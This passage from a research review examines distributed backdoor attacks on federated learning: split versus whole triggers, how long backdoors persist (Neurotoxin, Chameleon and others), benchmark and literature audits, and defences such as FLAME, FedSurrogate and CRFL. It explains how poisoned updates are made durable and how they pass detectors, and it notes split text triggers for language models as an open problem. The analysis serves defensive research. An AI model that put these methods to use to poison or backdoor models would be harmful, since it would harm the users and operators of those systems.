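The first row reproduces the advantage Xie and colleagues reported. The second shows that the same four attackers would have kept a stronger backdoor if each had used the whole trigger. The last two rows imply that one attacker sending four updates kept about 6.7 points more on average than the group that split the trigger. This difference agrees with the CIFAR-10 result in the appendix test where the single attacker poisoned a smaller share of each batch.

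The distributed attack's backdoor persists here mainly because the attackers send four updates. The evidence covers only one network on CIFAR-10, with only four usable seeds in the first two rows, and does not cover the much larger gap on MNIST. Lian and colleagues matched the original attack's effective scale but not its learning rates.

### A hundred honest rounds after an unscaled attack

In the main experiment, Lian and colleagues removed the malicious clients after the 200-round attack and trained for another 100 rounds. These are the average success rates at the end, under random participation:

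| Dataset and network | Single attacker | Whole-trigger group | Split group | Overlap group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 81.6% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 18.4% | 67.3% | 29.0% | 64.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 62.3% | 96.1% | 98.2% | 99.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 19.0% | 79.3% | 25.3% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 17.2% | 53.2% | 43.6% | 56.6% |
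| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 23.7% | 60.8% | 44.3% | 58.8% |

Backdoors in the fully connected networks hardly faded, while those on CIFAR-10 lost between a quarter and two-thirds of their success rate. The whole-trigger group was still well ahead of the single attacker in every row. A small part of that lead arises because the 100 rounds are counted from the close of the attack window, not from each attack's last update. With random sampling, the single attacker's last update should come an average of about nine rounds before the window closes, and the group's about two.

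On ResNet-18, the split-trigger and whole-trigger groups were level when the attack ended. A hundred rounds later, the split-trigger group was 9.6 points behind, though not in every seed. On VGG-11, it was 16.5 points behind and trailed in every seed. In the compact layout, which Xie and colleagues used, splitting the trigger made the CIFAR-10 backdoor fade faster.

The opposite happened when the bars were at the corners. This table shows the split group's lead over the whole-trigger group after 100 honest rounds, in percentage points:

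| Dataset and network | Compact | Corners |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −9.6 | +16.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | −16.5 | +10.0 |
| Greyscale CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −7.0 | +18.5 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | −1.3 | +2.6 |

With the bars in the corners, the split group led the whole-trigger group in every row and every seed. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, its lead was 7.1 points when the attack stopped and more than doubled afterwards. Moving the bars to the corners raised the whole-trigger group's success rate after 100 rounds by 2.3 points and the split group's by 28.5 points, to about 72%. In an intermediate layout, with the bars 8 pixels apart, the split group led by 3.8 points.

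It is unknown why separated pieces last longer. Xie and colleagues had similarly found that backdoors whose trigger bars had no gap between them faded faster on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. But placing the pieces in the corners worked badly in their scaled attack, both at injection and later, so distance does not help in every kind of attack.

Overlapping pieces largely removed the disadvantage of the compact layout. On CIFAR-10, giving each client two bars instead of one kept 13.0 more points of the success rate on ResNet-18 and 14.4 more on VGG-11. The overlap group's backdoors lasted about as long as the whole-trigger group's, although the overlap group used half as many trigger pixels. When Lian and colleagues matched the pixel counts by having the whole-trigger group poison half as many images, the overlap group was 6.8 points ahead on ResNet-18 and led in every seed. Overlap improved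 the split attack's persistence more than its initial success rate, which had differed by only 2.1 points.

The attack's schedule mattered more than how the attackers divided the trigger. Forced participation packed about the same number of updates into 20 rounds. On ResNet-18, the whole-trigger group had a higher success rate at the end of the attack under forced participation than under the other schedule (92.0% against 87.0%), but a much lower one after 100 honest rounds (32.0% against 53.2%). On MNIST with the convolutional network, the final success rates were 30.0% under forced participation and 67.3% under the other schedule.

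Forced participation can therefore make an attack look stronger while it runs and weaker afterwards. This may be partly because the model under random participation had trained for 180 more rounds by the time the attack ended, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors last longer in a model that is closer to convergence. Spreading out the attackers' updates may also help the backdoor last, because the model has to relearn it after honest rounds have partly erased it. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

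### Attacks designed to last

**Combinations of pieces.** The 14-client attack in *Beyond Traditional Threats*, which the paper calls FCBA, aims for persistence, on the theory that honest updates cannot remove a more complete pattern as easily. After 120 honest rounds, its success rate and that of the ordinary distributed attack were:

| Dataset | Combinations, 14 clients | Ordinary distributed attack, 4 clients |
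|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.52% | 64.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.52% | 70.72% |
| GTSRB (16 of its 43 classes) | 57.78% | 0.95% |

The ordinary distributed attack does not reliably persist, as the 0.95% result shows. The new attack also had an advantage in the comparison because it sent more scaled updates. Two controls gave the ordinary attack 14 updates as well. When four clients sent them, persistence improved on all three datasets, so some of the gain comes from sending more updates. When 14 clients sent them, the effect varied by dataset, and the paper does not clearly explain the difference. The combinations still did better than either control.

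The paper also supports its explanation with t-SNE, which plots a network's internal representations as points in two dimensions. After the combination attack, clean and triggered images of the digit 3 stayed further apart on the plot for longer. This is weak evidence because t-SNE distorts distances, and any backdoor that still works should separate the two kinds of image.

Lian and colleagues compared combinations of trigger parts with 14 clients that each used the whole trigger. After 100 honest rounds, the combinations led by 9.1 points on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and by 1.9 points on Fashion-MNIST with the convolutional network. Both leads were larger than at the end of the attack, so the combinations seem to slow forgetting. But the number of clients mattered far more. Going from one whole-trigger attacker to 14 added 58.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 83.4 points on Fashion-MNIST after 100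 rounds.

Lian and colleagues report that SATA's clients sometimes train on one another's pieces of the trigger, limit the size of their updates, and build up the attack gradually over the first 20 rounds. The attack's success rate was 86.7% after 200 rounds of attack and 100 honest rounds, but this is the best of three runs, so the typical result may be lower.

CoBA is a useful comparison with attacks that split the trigger, because its malicious clients coordinate closely but all train on the same complete trigger. They optimise this trigger together with their local models, while penalties keep those models from drifting too far. With 20% of clients malicious, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 60% for 100 honest rounds.

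Neurotoxin puts the backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change. In most training steps, a small number of parameters account for most of the length of the honest update. The attacker finds these parameters from the previous round's shared update and avoids changing them when training the backdoor. The previous update is only an estimate of what honest clients will change next, so the method relies on the same parameters being active from round to round.

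Zhang and colleagues tested Neurotoxin on a word model trained on Reddit posts, with 8,000 clients and ten selected per round. After the attack stopped, the ordinary backdoor's accuracy fell below 50% in 11 rounds and reached zero in 24. With Neurotoxin, accuracy stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170. The server clipped long updates throughout, and the attacker controlled one client in each of at least 40 rounds. In the abstract, they claim only a doubling of durability, which is a safer summary of the paper's ten tasks than the sixfold gain on this one.

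Neurotoxin could also plant a backdoor triggered by a single word, which earlier attacks could not do because honest clients almost always overwrite the word's embedding.

Dai and Li used their findings on interferers and facilitators to design Chameleon, a two-stage attack. The malicious client first trains the part of the network that turns images into internal representations. It uses contrastive learning to move the representations of poisoned images towards those of the target class and away from those of ordinary images in their original class. The client then freezes that part and trains the final classifier.

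On three image datasets, with norm clipping on the server, Chameleon's backdoors lasted 1.2 to 4 times as long as those of earlier attacks. The earlier backdoors faded quickly in deeper networks, while the durability of Chameleon's backdoors depended less on the choice of network.

*SPA* (2025) describes a similar strategy of placing backdoor features among those of the target class. Three malicious clients, sampled at random, attacked between rounds 2,000 and 2,100. The success rate stayed above 90% until the experiment ended at round 3,000, so the backdoor may have lasted much longer. Most of the attacks in the comparison faded quickly, but A3FL, another single-client method, did not.

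### Why the figures cannot be ranked

These results come from very different attacks and tests:

| Attack | Malicious updates before the stop | Reported persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distributed attack, MNIST | 4, scaled | 89% after 50 rounds |
| Combinations of pieces, MNIST | 14, scaled | 99.5% after 120 rounds |
| SATA, CIFAR-10 | About 200, over 200 rounds | 86.7% after 100 rounds, best of three runs |
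| CoBA | About 2 per round, total unclear | Above 60% after 100 rounds |
| Neurotoxin, Reddit | At least 40, clipped | Above 50% for 67 rounds |
| Chameleon, image datasets | Varies, clipped | 1.2 to 4 times the lifespan of earlier attacks |
| SPA | Three clients over 100 rounds | Above 90% for about 900 rounds |

Working out a backdoor's lifespan requires the whole curve of its success rate over successive rounds, not just the rate after a fixed number of them. Chameleon's ratio depends on which earlier attack it is compared with. How much a backdoor fades over a hundred honest rounds depends on the honest clients' learning rate, how much data they train on and how far the model has converged.

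How long backdoors lasted in models trained on Reddit data varied widely with the experimental setting. In the Neurotoxin experiments, the accuracy of the ordinary backdoor fell below 50% within 11 rounds. Dao and colleagues used model replacement to attack a recurrent word model trained on Reddit posts, and the backdoor's accuracy stayed above 95% for all 200 honest rounds they tested. Their attack ran for 200 rounds with 10% of clients malicious, whereas in the Neurotoxin experiments the attacker had far fewer clients and the server clipped updates. Dao and colleagues found similar persistence in a model that classifies the sentiment of tweets, whose clean accuracy dropped by more than 3% when the attack began and then recovered.

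Lian and colleagues found no study of a multi-client attack that compared its persistence with Neurotoxin or Chameleon on the same schedule. Their adaptation of Neurotoxin still trailed the plain single attacker on CIFAR-10 after 100 honest rounds, by 3.8 points on ResNet-18 and 4.8 on VGG-11, and it trailed in every seed. The original method nearly always extended a backdoor's life, so either the adaptation weakened the method or the benefit depends on conditions such as clipping and a fixed attack schedule. It will remain unclear whether several clients can make a backdoor last longer than one client using a method built for durability until someone compares the original code with a group of attackers, giving both the same number of updates.

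## Benchmarks, literature audits and tests of other defences

Researchers who propose an attack choose their own test settings, which usually suit the attack. A benchmark runs many attacks and defences with the same clients, data and schedule, so differences in the results are more likely to come from the attacks. BackFed, a benchmark by Dao and colleagues, includes 14 attacks and 17 defences. In its tests, the distributed attack did worse than an attack in which each attacker used the whole trigger.

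### The split attack in a shared benchmark

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, 10 of 100 clients are malicious, and the server selects 10 clients at random each round. A ResNet-18 first trains for 2,000 honest rounds and reaches 74% accuracy. For the next 300 rounds, any selected malicious client poisons 20 of every 64 images, and another 300 honest rounds follow. Dao and colleagues average the success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack. They also use FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, and treat each of its 3,550 writers as a client. The server selects 30 of these clients each round.

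In the whole-trigger attack, every malicious client trains on the whole trigger. The split attack has the same number of malicious clients, but each trains on a piece of the trigger, and the pieces together have as many pixels as the whole trigger. With plain averaging, the whole-trigger attack had a success rate of 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 65.2% on FEMNIST, compared with 37.8% and 0.2% for the split attack.

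On CIFAR-10, the whole-trigger backdoor stayed above 50% success for 263 of the 300 honest rounds. The split backdoor was never above 50% in those rounds, but this is little evidence of how quickly it faded, because its success rate never exceeded 46.1%.

Dao and colleagues overstate the conflict when they write that their result directly contradicts the findings of Xie and colleagues, because the earlier experiments compared four attackers with one.

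### Does timing explain the weakness?

Dao and colleagues blame random client sampling. In the original repeated attack, the server averaged the updates for all the trigger pieces in every round, but in the benchmark's CIFAR-10 setting only about a quarter of rounds have two or more malicious clients. They argue that the updates for separate pieces then no longer reinforce one another, and they report that the split attack became stronger and lasted longer when every piece was again included in every round.

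Timing may contribute, but other experiments suggest that it is not the main cause. In the controlled comparison by Lian and colleagues, the split and whole-trigger groups were almost level on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 under random sampling. Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), who propose a defence in *FedSurrogate*, ran the opposite test without presenting it as one. All 20 of their clients took part in every round, and four were malicious, so the pieces always arrived together. These were the success rates with plain averaging:

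| Dataset | Whole trigger | Split trigger |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.97% | 99.20% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 97.71% | 96.57% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.77% | 46.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.03% | 34.41% |

(The paper's background section describes the whole-trigger attack as the work of one client, but in the experiments every malicious client uses the whole trigger.)

On the two sets of colour photographs, the split attack was much weaker even with perfect timing. The trigger there was a red square of only nine pixels, so each client's piece was tiny, and Xie and colleagues had found that very small pieces tend to fail. The malicious clients' local training may also matter. Lian and colleagues found that split attackers need more local training on small convolutional networks, the kind Dao and colleagues used for FEMNIST.

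The split trigger was also far from the strongest attack in the benchmark. A3FL and IBA, which optimise the trigger against the current model and share it among the malicious clients, reached success rates of 96.9% and 100% on CIFAR-10 with plain averaging. IBA reached 100% against all but one of the defences in the CIFAR-10 tests. However, its trigger already had a success rate of up to 60% before any client poisoned the model, so part of its success comes from fooling an ordinary classifier.

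### What the literature audits found

Lian and colleagues reviewed which comparisons earlier studies had included. They searched three databases for phrases such as "distributed backdoor" and "split trigger", with a cutoff of 5 November 2026, and found 86 records. They removed duplicates, irrelevant reports and papers without an accessible full text, which left 15 studies, then added four through citations and searches for named methods.

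None of the nineteen studies compared split and whole triggers with the same attackers. Twelve reported no measurements after poisoning stopped, so they cannot support a claim about persistence. None tested every combination of pieces to find out whether the model had learned the whole trigger or several smaller ones. Most reported how many clients were malicious, but not how many of them took part in each round.

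A second audit covers papers that use the distributed attack to test something else. Lian and colleagues chose fifteen papers from major security and machine-learning venues between 2021 and 2025, eleven on defences and four on attacks. None tested whether single pieces of the trigger still worked after the defence. Four did not report how many clients carried out the attack, and eight did not say whether the server sampled those clients or the experimenters forced them into rounds. Only one stated whether the malicious updates were scaled.

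The reported settings vary widely. One defence was tested against the distributed attack with 4 malicious clients out of 40, and another with 6 out of 10, a majority.

Lian and colleagues also ran experiments because an audit like this can show only that the published comparisons do not support a claim, not that the claim is false. Researchers who propose an attack may also have run a comparison that they left out of the paper.

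The choice of sources also limits the findings. The search depended on particular phrases, and Lian and colleagues could not assess eight relevant reports in full. Language models helped with screening and extraction. The researchers checked every decision, but no second person independently repeated the first screening. The researchers selected the fifteen papers by hand, so "none of fifteen" is not an estimate for the whole field.

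Comparisons with equal numbers of attackers existed outside the nineteen studies, including in BackFed and *FedSurrogate*. Among the fifteen papers, one deliberately included a whole-trigger attack with the same attackers, and three more had one in their set-ups. Lian and colleagues found that none of the four presented it as a test of splitting the trigger, so the data were available before anyone used them for that purpose.

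Reading papers also does not reveal errors in their code. Dao and colleagues found that most attack implementations add the trigger after normalising the image, although a real attacker would have to add it before. They also found that A3FL's code clipped poisoned images to an impossible range, and that fixing this made the attack much less effective. They report that the experiments for Neurotoxin, the attack designed for durability, used the same data to train and test the backdoor, so they may overstate how long it persists.

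In their benchmark, the persistence results for Neurotoxin and Chameleon depended on whether the malicious clients shared one dataset, which is another reason such results are hard to compare. When the attackers held different data, each chose different parameters to attack, which Dao and colleagues think made the backdoor easier to forget. They also found that a higher server learning rate made a backdoor grow faster during the attack and fade faster afterwards.

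### Geometric median, Multi-Krum and Bulyan

Xie and colleagues tested their attack against three aggregation rules besides FoolsGold. Robust federated aggregation (RFA) replaces the average of the updates with their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \sum_i \|z - \Delta_i\|$$

If nine clients send 0 for a parameter and one sends 100, the average is 10 but the median is 0, and the median stays 0 even if the attacker sends 1,000 instead. The server finds the median by repeatedly averaging the updates, each time giving less weight to those far from the current estimate. The median can tolerate outliers as long as they hold less than half of the total weight.

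On Tiny-ImageNet, the single attacker with the whole trigger failed against RFA for at least 80 rounds, while the distributed attack succeeded. The distributed attack was also faster on the other three datasets, and its success rate was much higher on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Xie and colleagues explain this by the distance between each malicious update and the final median:

| Dataset | Distributed attackers | Single attacker |
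|---|---|---|
| Loan records | 0.71 to 0.75 | 0.81 |
| MNIST | 1.03 to 1.48 | 2.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | 148 to 175 | 196 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 43 to 397 | 431 |

The distributed attackers were closer to the median on every dataset, which Xie and colleagues take as evidence that distributed updates are harder to detect. But four of the ten clients were attackers (three on the loan data), and their updates also count towards the median. Similar updates from several attackers shift the median towards them, so their distances from it would probably shrink even if each attacker used the whole trigger. On the loan data, the difference is also much smaller than the reported spread of about 0.5.

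In the BackFed tests on CIFAR-10, RFA made both attacks stronger. The whole-trigger attack's success rate rose from 58.2% to 81.0%, and the split attack's from 37.8% to 61.6%. Unscaled malicious updates do not stand out much, so RFA's median is unlikely to discount them much. It may instead discount honest clients with unusual data.

Multi-Krum discards the updates that are farthest from their neighbours. If there are $n$ clients and the server expects $f$ attackers, each update gets the score

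$$s_i = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2$$

where $\mathcal{N}_i$ holds the $n-f-2$ updates closest to it. Xie and colleagues used 12 clients with $f = 4$ on the image datasets, so each score covers six neighbours, and the server averages the eight updates with the lowest scores. An attacker has only three accomplices, so even if all four send identical updates, each also has to lie close to three honest ones.

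Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to select $n-2f$ updates, then averages only the values nearest the median for each parameter. With $n=20$ clients and $f=4$ attackers, it selects 12 updates and averages four values per parameter.

The single attacker failed on all four datasets under both rules. The distributed attack did better on CIFAR-10 under both rules and on Tiny-ImageNet under Multi-Krum, but it also did badly on the loan and MNIST datasets. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of those two tasks, where honest clients quickly agree on a direction.

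These results have the same problem as the others. The single attacker had to get past a server that discarded four updates, while the distributed attack had four chances to get an update accepted. The share of malicious clients also differed between tests, at 40% for RFA, 33% for Multi-Krum and 20% for Bulyan on the image datasets, so the results do not show which rule is strongest.

Dao and colleagues found that, with equal numbers of attackers, Multi-Krum limited the success rate on CIFAR-10 to 12.2% for the whole-trigger attack and 3.4% for the split-trigger attack. They told the server how many malicious clients were in each round, which a real server would not know. Krum, which keeps only one update, also did well against unscaled attacks. However, scaled whole-trigger attacks had a 75.8% success rate against it because the malicious updates were closer to one another than the honest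 ones were.

### Whether detectors miss split updates

BackFed also measures how many malicious updates each detector catches, which is a more direct test of stealth than the success rate. These are the CIFAR-10 results in rounds with at least one attacker:

| Detector | Caught, whole trigger | Caught, split trigger | Success, whole trigger | Success, split trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 11.5% | 35.6% | 84.2% | 49.6% |
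| DeepSight | 10.4% | 16.6% | 68.2% | 24.3% |
| RFLBAT | 36.2% | 37.9% | 39.0% | 16.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 83.7% | 12.2% | 3.4% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 66.6% | 100.0% | 81.6% | 2.1% |
| FLDetector | 20.0% | 20.0% | 51.9% | 30.4% |

(The success rates are averages over the last 30 rounds of the attack.)

Every detector caught split updates at least as often as whole-trigger ones, except BackdoorIndicator on FEMNIST, which caught 42.7% of the whole-trigger updates and 24.0% of the split ones. The overall pattern agrees with the filter results of Lian and colleagues.

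BackdoorIndicator plants a harmless test task in the model and checks which clients' updates preserve it. Its perfect score on CIFAR-10 is misleading, because only 13.7% of the updates it flagged were malicious. In rounds with an attacker, about 15% of clients are malicious on average, so flagging every client would have worked about as well.

### Defences from 2025 and 2026

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025) introduces AlignIns, which examines the direction of each update at several levels of detail and removes updates that do not fit. According to Lian and colleagues, the paper tested the distributed attack with 20% malicious clients and did not specify whether those clients took part in every round.

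FedSurrogate, the defence proposed by Abacha and colleagues, compares updates layer by layer. For each layer, it measures how much the clients' updates disagree in direction, and it keeps the five layers with the most disagreement, on the theory that the backdoor is concentrated there. It then works in three steps:

1. The server groups clients by their updates to those five layers and provisionally trusts the largest group.
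2. It checks how well each client agrees with the others over many rounds, which can remove a trusted client or clear a suspect.
3. It replaces the five layers of each remaining suspect with those of a similar trusted client and gives the result 0.3 of normal weight.

The last step lets the server keep what a wrongly suspected client has learned in its other layers. The method assumes that most clients are honest, and it requires access to individual updates.

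Abacha and colleagues tested AlignIns, FedSurrogate and several other defences with four malicious clients among 20. On CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Defence | Success, whole trigger | Success, split trigger | Clean accuracy, split trigger | Attackers caught, split trigger | Honest clients flagged, split trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.77% | 46.42% | 90.15% | n/a | n/a |
| FLShield | 99.74% | 28.62% | 89.86% | 12.5% | 5.4% |
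| AlignIns | 87.76% | 1.03% | 87.75% | 35.0% | 42.2% |
| FLAME | 1.91% | 2.12% | 83.19% | 99.8% | 31.9% |
| FedSurrogate | 1.59% | 1.66% | 88.10% | 99.5% | 5.2% |

AlignIns stopped the split attack but not the whole-trigger attack, so testing it only on the split attack would have made it look reliable. It also flagged a larger share of honest clients than of malicious ones, so it probably stopped the split attack partly because that attack was weak. On Fashion-MNIST, where the split attack was strong, AlignIns failed against both (95.00% for the split trigger and 95.42% for the whole one).

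FedSurrogate kept the split attack's success rate below 2% on all four datasets. Its designers ran these tests themselves, and none of the three attacks they used was built to evade it. The paper also claims the lowest rate of wrongly flagged clients in every test, but its own results for Neurotoxin on CIFAR-100 show that FoolsGold wrongly flagged 1.0% of the honest clients and FedSurrogate 7.9%. FoolsGold also caught slightly more of the attackers in that test, 99.8% compared with 98.8%.

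The same experiments tested FoolsGold against split and whole triggers with four attackers each, a comparison missing from the attack papers. FoolsGold caught the split attackers slightly less often on all four datasets, by 2 to 7 percentage points, as one would expect if separate pieces make updates less alike. The split attack had the higher backdoor success rate on MNIST (7.12% against 0.16%) and CIFAR-100 (10.35% against 0.27%), while the whole trigger did far better on CIFAR-10 (70.43% against 5.71%). On Fashion-MNIST, both exceeded 97%. The results do not include the spread across runs, so the small differences may be noise.

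In BackFed, which samples clients at random, the whole trigger had a far higher attack success rate against FoolsGold on CIFAR-10 than the distributed trigger (86.5% vs. 22.6%). But most rounds had at most one attacker, so FoolsGold had little to compare.

These tests all assume many attackers. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026), which also tests the distributed attack, uses 20 clients that all take part in every round, with 30% of them malicious by default. Such shares are plausible if several members of a small group of hospitals or banks collude, but they are thousands of times higher than the roughly 0.01% of phones that an attacker could realistically compromise.

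### A certified defence

Only experiments support the defences above, and a new attack may defeat them. *CRFL* (2021) offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Three of the four researchers who introduced the distributed attack also worked on CRFL.

During training, the server limits the size of the shared model's parameters and adds random Gaussian noise to them. These steps keep the attacker's influence on the final model small. At test time, the server makes many copies of the final model, adds fresh noise to each and takes a majority vote of their predictions on each input. A small change to the parameters can change only a few votes, so it will not overturn a large majority.

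The method computes a radius for each test input. If the attacker's total change to the training data is smaller than the radius, the model provably gives the same answer as it would have without the attack. Because the server clips the shared model rather than the individual updates, the method should also work with secure aggregation.

The guarantee covers each input separately, so some inputs may have a large radius and others none. It ensures only that the model gives the same answer as a clean model would, and that answer may be wrong. It doesn't cover attacks larger than the radius. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* points out that more noise gives a stronger guarantee but noticeably lowers accuracy.

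Lian and colleagues record that the CRFL paper did not test split triggers. Two later studies of split-trigger attacks included CRFL, but Lian and colleagues' coding does not give the success rates.

### Language models and deployed systems

Almost all the evidence on split triggers comes from images, with some from graphs and loan records. Dao and colleagues attacked two language models, but they used model replacement and a complete trigger sentence, and the malicious clients poisoned all of their examples, which is an extreme setting. The high persistence of those backdoors is therefore not evidence about split triggers.

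Lian and colleagues list split text triggers as an open problem in federated instruction tuning, which trains a language model to follow instructions using data from many clients. Each malicious client could train on one word of a phrase, and the attacker would later use the whole phrase as the trigger. In Zhang and colleagues' Neurotoxin experiments, a single word could work as a trigger, so the separate words might also work on their own, as the pieces of image triggers do. Neither the benchmark nor the controlled comparison tested this.

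Dao, Lian, Abacha and their respective colleagues all ran their experiments in simulation, and Lian and colleagues state that theirs involved no deployed system. Simulations can show what happens once an attacker controls a given share of clients, but not how often anyone gains that control. Dao and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed numbers of clients and attackers may not match real systems, where devices join and leave unpredictably. Evidence from deployed systems would be hard to collect, because a backdoored model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger, and secure aggregation would hide the updates that could identify the attacker.
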